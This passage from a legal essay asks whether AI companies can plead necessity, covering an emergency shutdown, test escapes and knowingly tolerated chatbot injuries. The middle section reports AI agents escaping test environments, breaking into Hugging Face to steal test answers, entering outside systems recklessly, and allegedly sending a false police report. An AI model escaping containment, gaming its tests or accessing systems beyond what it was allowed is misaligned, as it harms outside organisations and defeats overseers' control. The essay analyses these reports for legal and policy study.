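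The states' rules matter most when the company is at fault for the dilemma it faces. It might have sold the service to hospitals knowing that it might have to switch it off suddenly, without asking whether they had a backup. Under New York's rule, it could then lose the defense for the shutdown. An executive who knew this might wait another hour to be sure, while the system reached more of the grid. Under Robinson's approach, the company would keep the defense for the shutdown but be liable for the sale, so she could order the shutdown immediately. The company would be equally liable if a government agency or the data center's owner had cut the power, because its recklessness forced somebody to do it. The patients' claim to compensation also does not depend on who shut the service down.

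### A safety test that harms outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In an August report, it acknowledged that the experimental models had bypassed its controls and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, though it may have meant its own customers' data.

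Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did.

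A developer could argue that such tests are necessary because people cannot guard against abilities they have never measured. This is a good argument for testing, but it does little to justify the break-ins, because nobody at either company chose them as the lesser evil. The break-ins were closer to accidents, though the companies built the systems and decided to test them. Any judgment should therefore focus on the earlier decision to run these tests in these surroundings.

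The necessity defense fails on several elements for that choice. Neither company has said that taking another month to check the connections would have led to a catastrophe. A better isolated environment was a lawful alternative, and OpenAI has since said it is setting one up. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but OpenAI's change still suggests that the alternative was feasible.

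The harm to Hugging Face also didn't help the test, because agents that steal the answers spoil the measurement the test was meant to produce. OpenAI did learn that its containment was weak, which is valuable, but it could have learned this by having the agents attack a copy of a network, or the real network of a company that had agreed to it.

It is less clear whether Congress has ruled out the defense. The main federal law against computer break-ins exempts authorized investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not AI safety tests. In the marijuana case, the U.S. Supreme Court inferred from a single exception that Congress had ruled out a necessity defense, and a court could do the same here. But the computer law mostly punishes intentional access, and a company that did not intend its agents to leave the test probably lacked the required intent. Negligence and consumer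 protection law fit these incidents better than criminal law does.

### What the lawsuits allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments on models. There can be a good reason to do so, because testers cannot measure what a model can do if it refuses to try, but removing one protection makes the others more important.

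The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details. If the state can prove dozens of earlier escapes, OpenAI would be in the position of Robinson's officer after several mistaken shootings. A first escape may be bad luck, but after many, a company knows that its next test could lead to another.

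OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. His point about other laboratories is fair if the complaint is that OpenAI is unusually careless. It helps OpenAI less on foreseeability, because each company should expect a problem that the whole industry has identified.

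Bonta is seeking civil remedies, not a criminal conviction. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also wants the court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance. The court in *Surocco* called the house that John Geary blew up a nuisance too, but Geary had acted without asking a judge. Because Bonta has gone to court first, nobody will need to plead necessity for enforcing the order if he wins.

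The nonprofits' lawsuit is broader. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also allege that the five companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

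The plaintiffs respond to the argument about rivals by writing, in a passage Swenson quotes, that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable." This is rhetorically effective but a little unfair, since each company claims that the *other* companies' development is inevitable. A better answer is that the lawsuit names all five companies. A court order that bound them all would remove much of each company's reason for refusing to stop alone, although it would not bind a laboratory in China.

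The companies did not immediately respond to Swenson's request for comment. No ruling on the merits of either lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the claims about what the companies knew and ignored remain allegations. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports show that AI agents entered outsiders' systems during tests.

### Known injuries over several years

The third case is closest to the general claim that present harms are justified. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot encourages delusions that put about 200 users a year in the hospital. Fixing the problem would take six months, and a less careful rival would pull ahead in that time. The company keeps selling the chatbot for five years without fixing it, and 1,000 people end up in the hospital. The company says the income and experience keep a safety-minded developer at the frontier.

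Real lawsuits contain some of these elements. Seven suits in California allege that OpenAI released a model despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida claims that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). A document from the Iowa Attorney General lists reported hospitalizations for psychosis and poisonings among the harms linked to chatbots. These allegations and reports do not show that any company decided to accept injuries to prevent a catastrophe.

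With the figures from the earlier example, the imaginary company can make an impressive calculation. If the six-month delay cut its chance of building the decisive system first from 30 percent to 20 percent, the overall risk of catastrophe would rise from 8.5 percent to 9 percent:

(0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 10) = 9 percent

Half a percentage point of eight billion people is 40 million expected deaths, compared with 1,000 people in the hospital. Someone who accepts these figures will find it hard to object to the company's choice by weighing the harms alone.

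But the whole benefit depends on the assumption that the company's system would be half as dangerous as its rival's. If both systems carried an 8 percent risk, finishing first would not reduce the danger, and the 1,000 injuries would bring no benefit. A company's behavior is the best evidence of whether it is more careful than its rivals, and this one has knowingly sold a harmful product for five years. The longer it does so, the less reason it has to claim that the world is safer if it finishes first.

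The company's case is weaker on the other elements of the defense. The catastrophe was not imminent on any day of the five years. The company could have warned users, kept the chatbot away from people who showed signs of delusion, sold a more limited version during the repairs, or raised money from investors instead. It could also have asked lawmakers to require the same repair of every company, which would have protected its lead. It planned to keep causing the injuries, so it was using necessity as standing authority for a policy, which Barak's reasoning rules out. After the first year, it also could not call the danger to its users an accident, because it knew roughly how many people the next year would injure.

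| Element | Emergency shutdown | Safety test that harms outsiders | Known injuries for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm avoided is greater | Met, if the evidence about the grid is sound | Disputed, since the value of the test is uncertain | Disputed, and dependent on guesses about rivals |
| The danger is imminent | Met | Failed | Failed |
| No reasonable lawful alternative | Met, unless a narrower shutdown would work | Failed, since better isolation was possible | Failed |
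| The harm is likely to prevent the danger | Disputed, since copies may exist elsewhere | Failed, since the break-in did not help the test | Disputed |
| The actor did not create the danger | Disputed, and dependent on the earlier sale | Disputed in the California lawsuit | Failed for the danger to users, disputed for the catastrophe |
| Lawmakers have not settled the matter | Met | Disputed | Disputed |

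The shutdown has the best claim to necessity, and in that case the company acts against its own commercial interest. In the other two, the company benefits from the conduct that causes the harm, either by developing its models faster or by continuing to sell them. Such a benefit is a useful warning sign that a necessity claim is weak, though the pattern need not hold in every case.

### Governments acting under a statute

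Governments also make the argument about rivals. Swenson describes President Trump as a proponent of rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China, and reports that he has so far encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. A government that tolerates some injuries for this reason does not need to plead necessity, just as a legislature does not need to when it raises a speed limit. But a government cannot use a company's possible excuse that it had no power to bind its domestic rivals, because it can bind everyone in its own country. It can also negotiate with other governments.

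On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes these events.

If a private group had forced the same models offline by breaking into a data center, its members would have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent and that they had no lawful alternative. The Commerce Department had to prove neither, because Congress has given it the power to restrict exports that threaten national security. It could act on a suspicion that would never support a necessity defense, and it could reverse the decision within three weeks when its view changed. People who relied on the models may have suffered from their sudden removal, as the patients would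 in the shutdown example, but their complaint would be about how the department used its power, not about whether it had committed a crime.

Statutory authority does not make the decision a good one. Congress wrote the export laws mainly with foreign buyers in mind, so using them to withdraw a model altogether stretches their purpose. An executive order issued the same month described the government's early access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to the article in Lawfare, the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

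This secrecy removes much of a statute's advantage over a plea of necessity, which is that everyone can read the rules in advance. A defendant who pleads necessity at least has to explain the emergency in open court. The export control law largely exempts the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, so an official who withdraws a model may never have to explain the decision publicly. Congress could fix this with a law written for AI that sets out what evidence an official needs before ordering a shutdown and how soon a judge must review the order.
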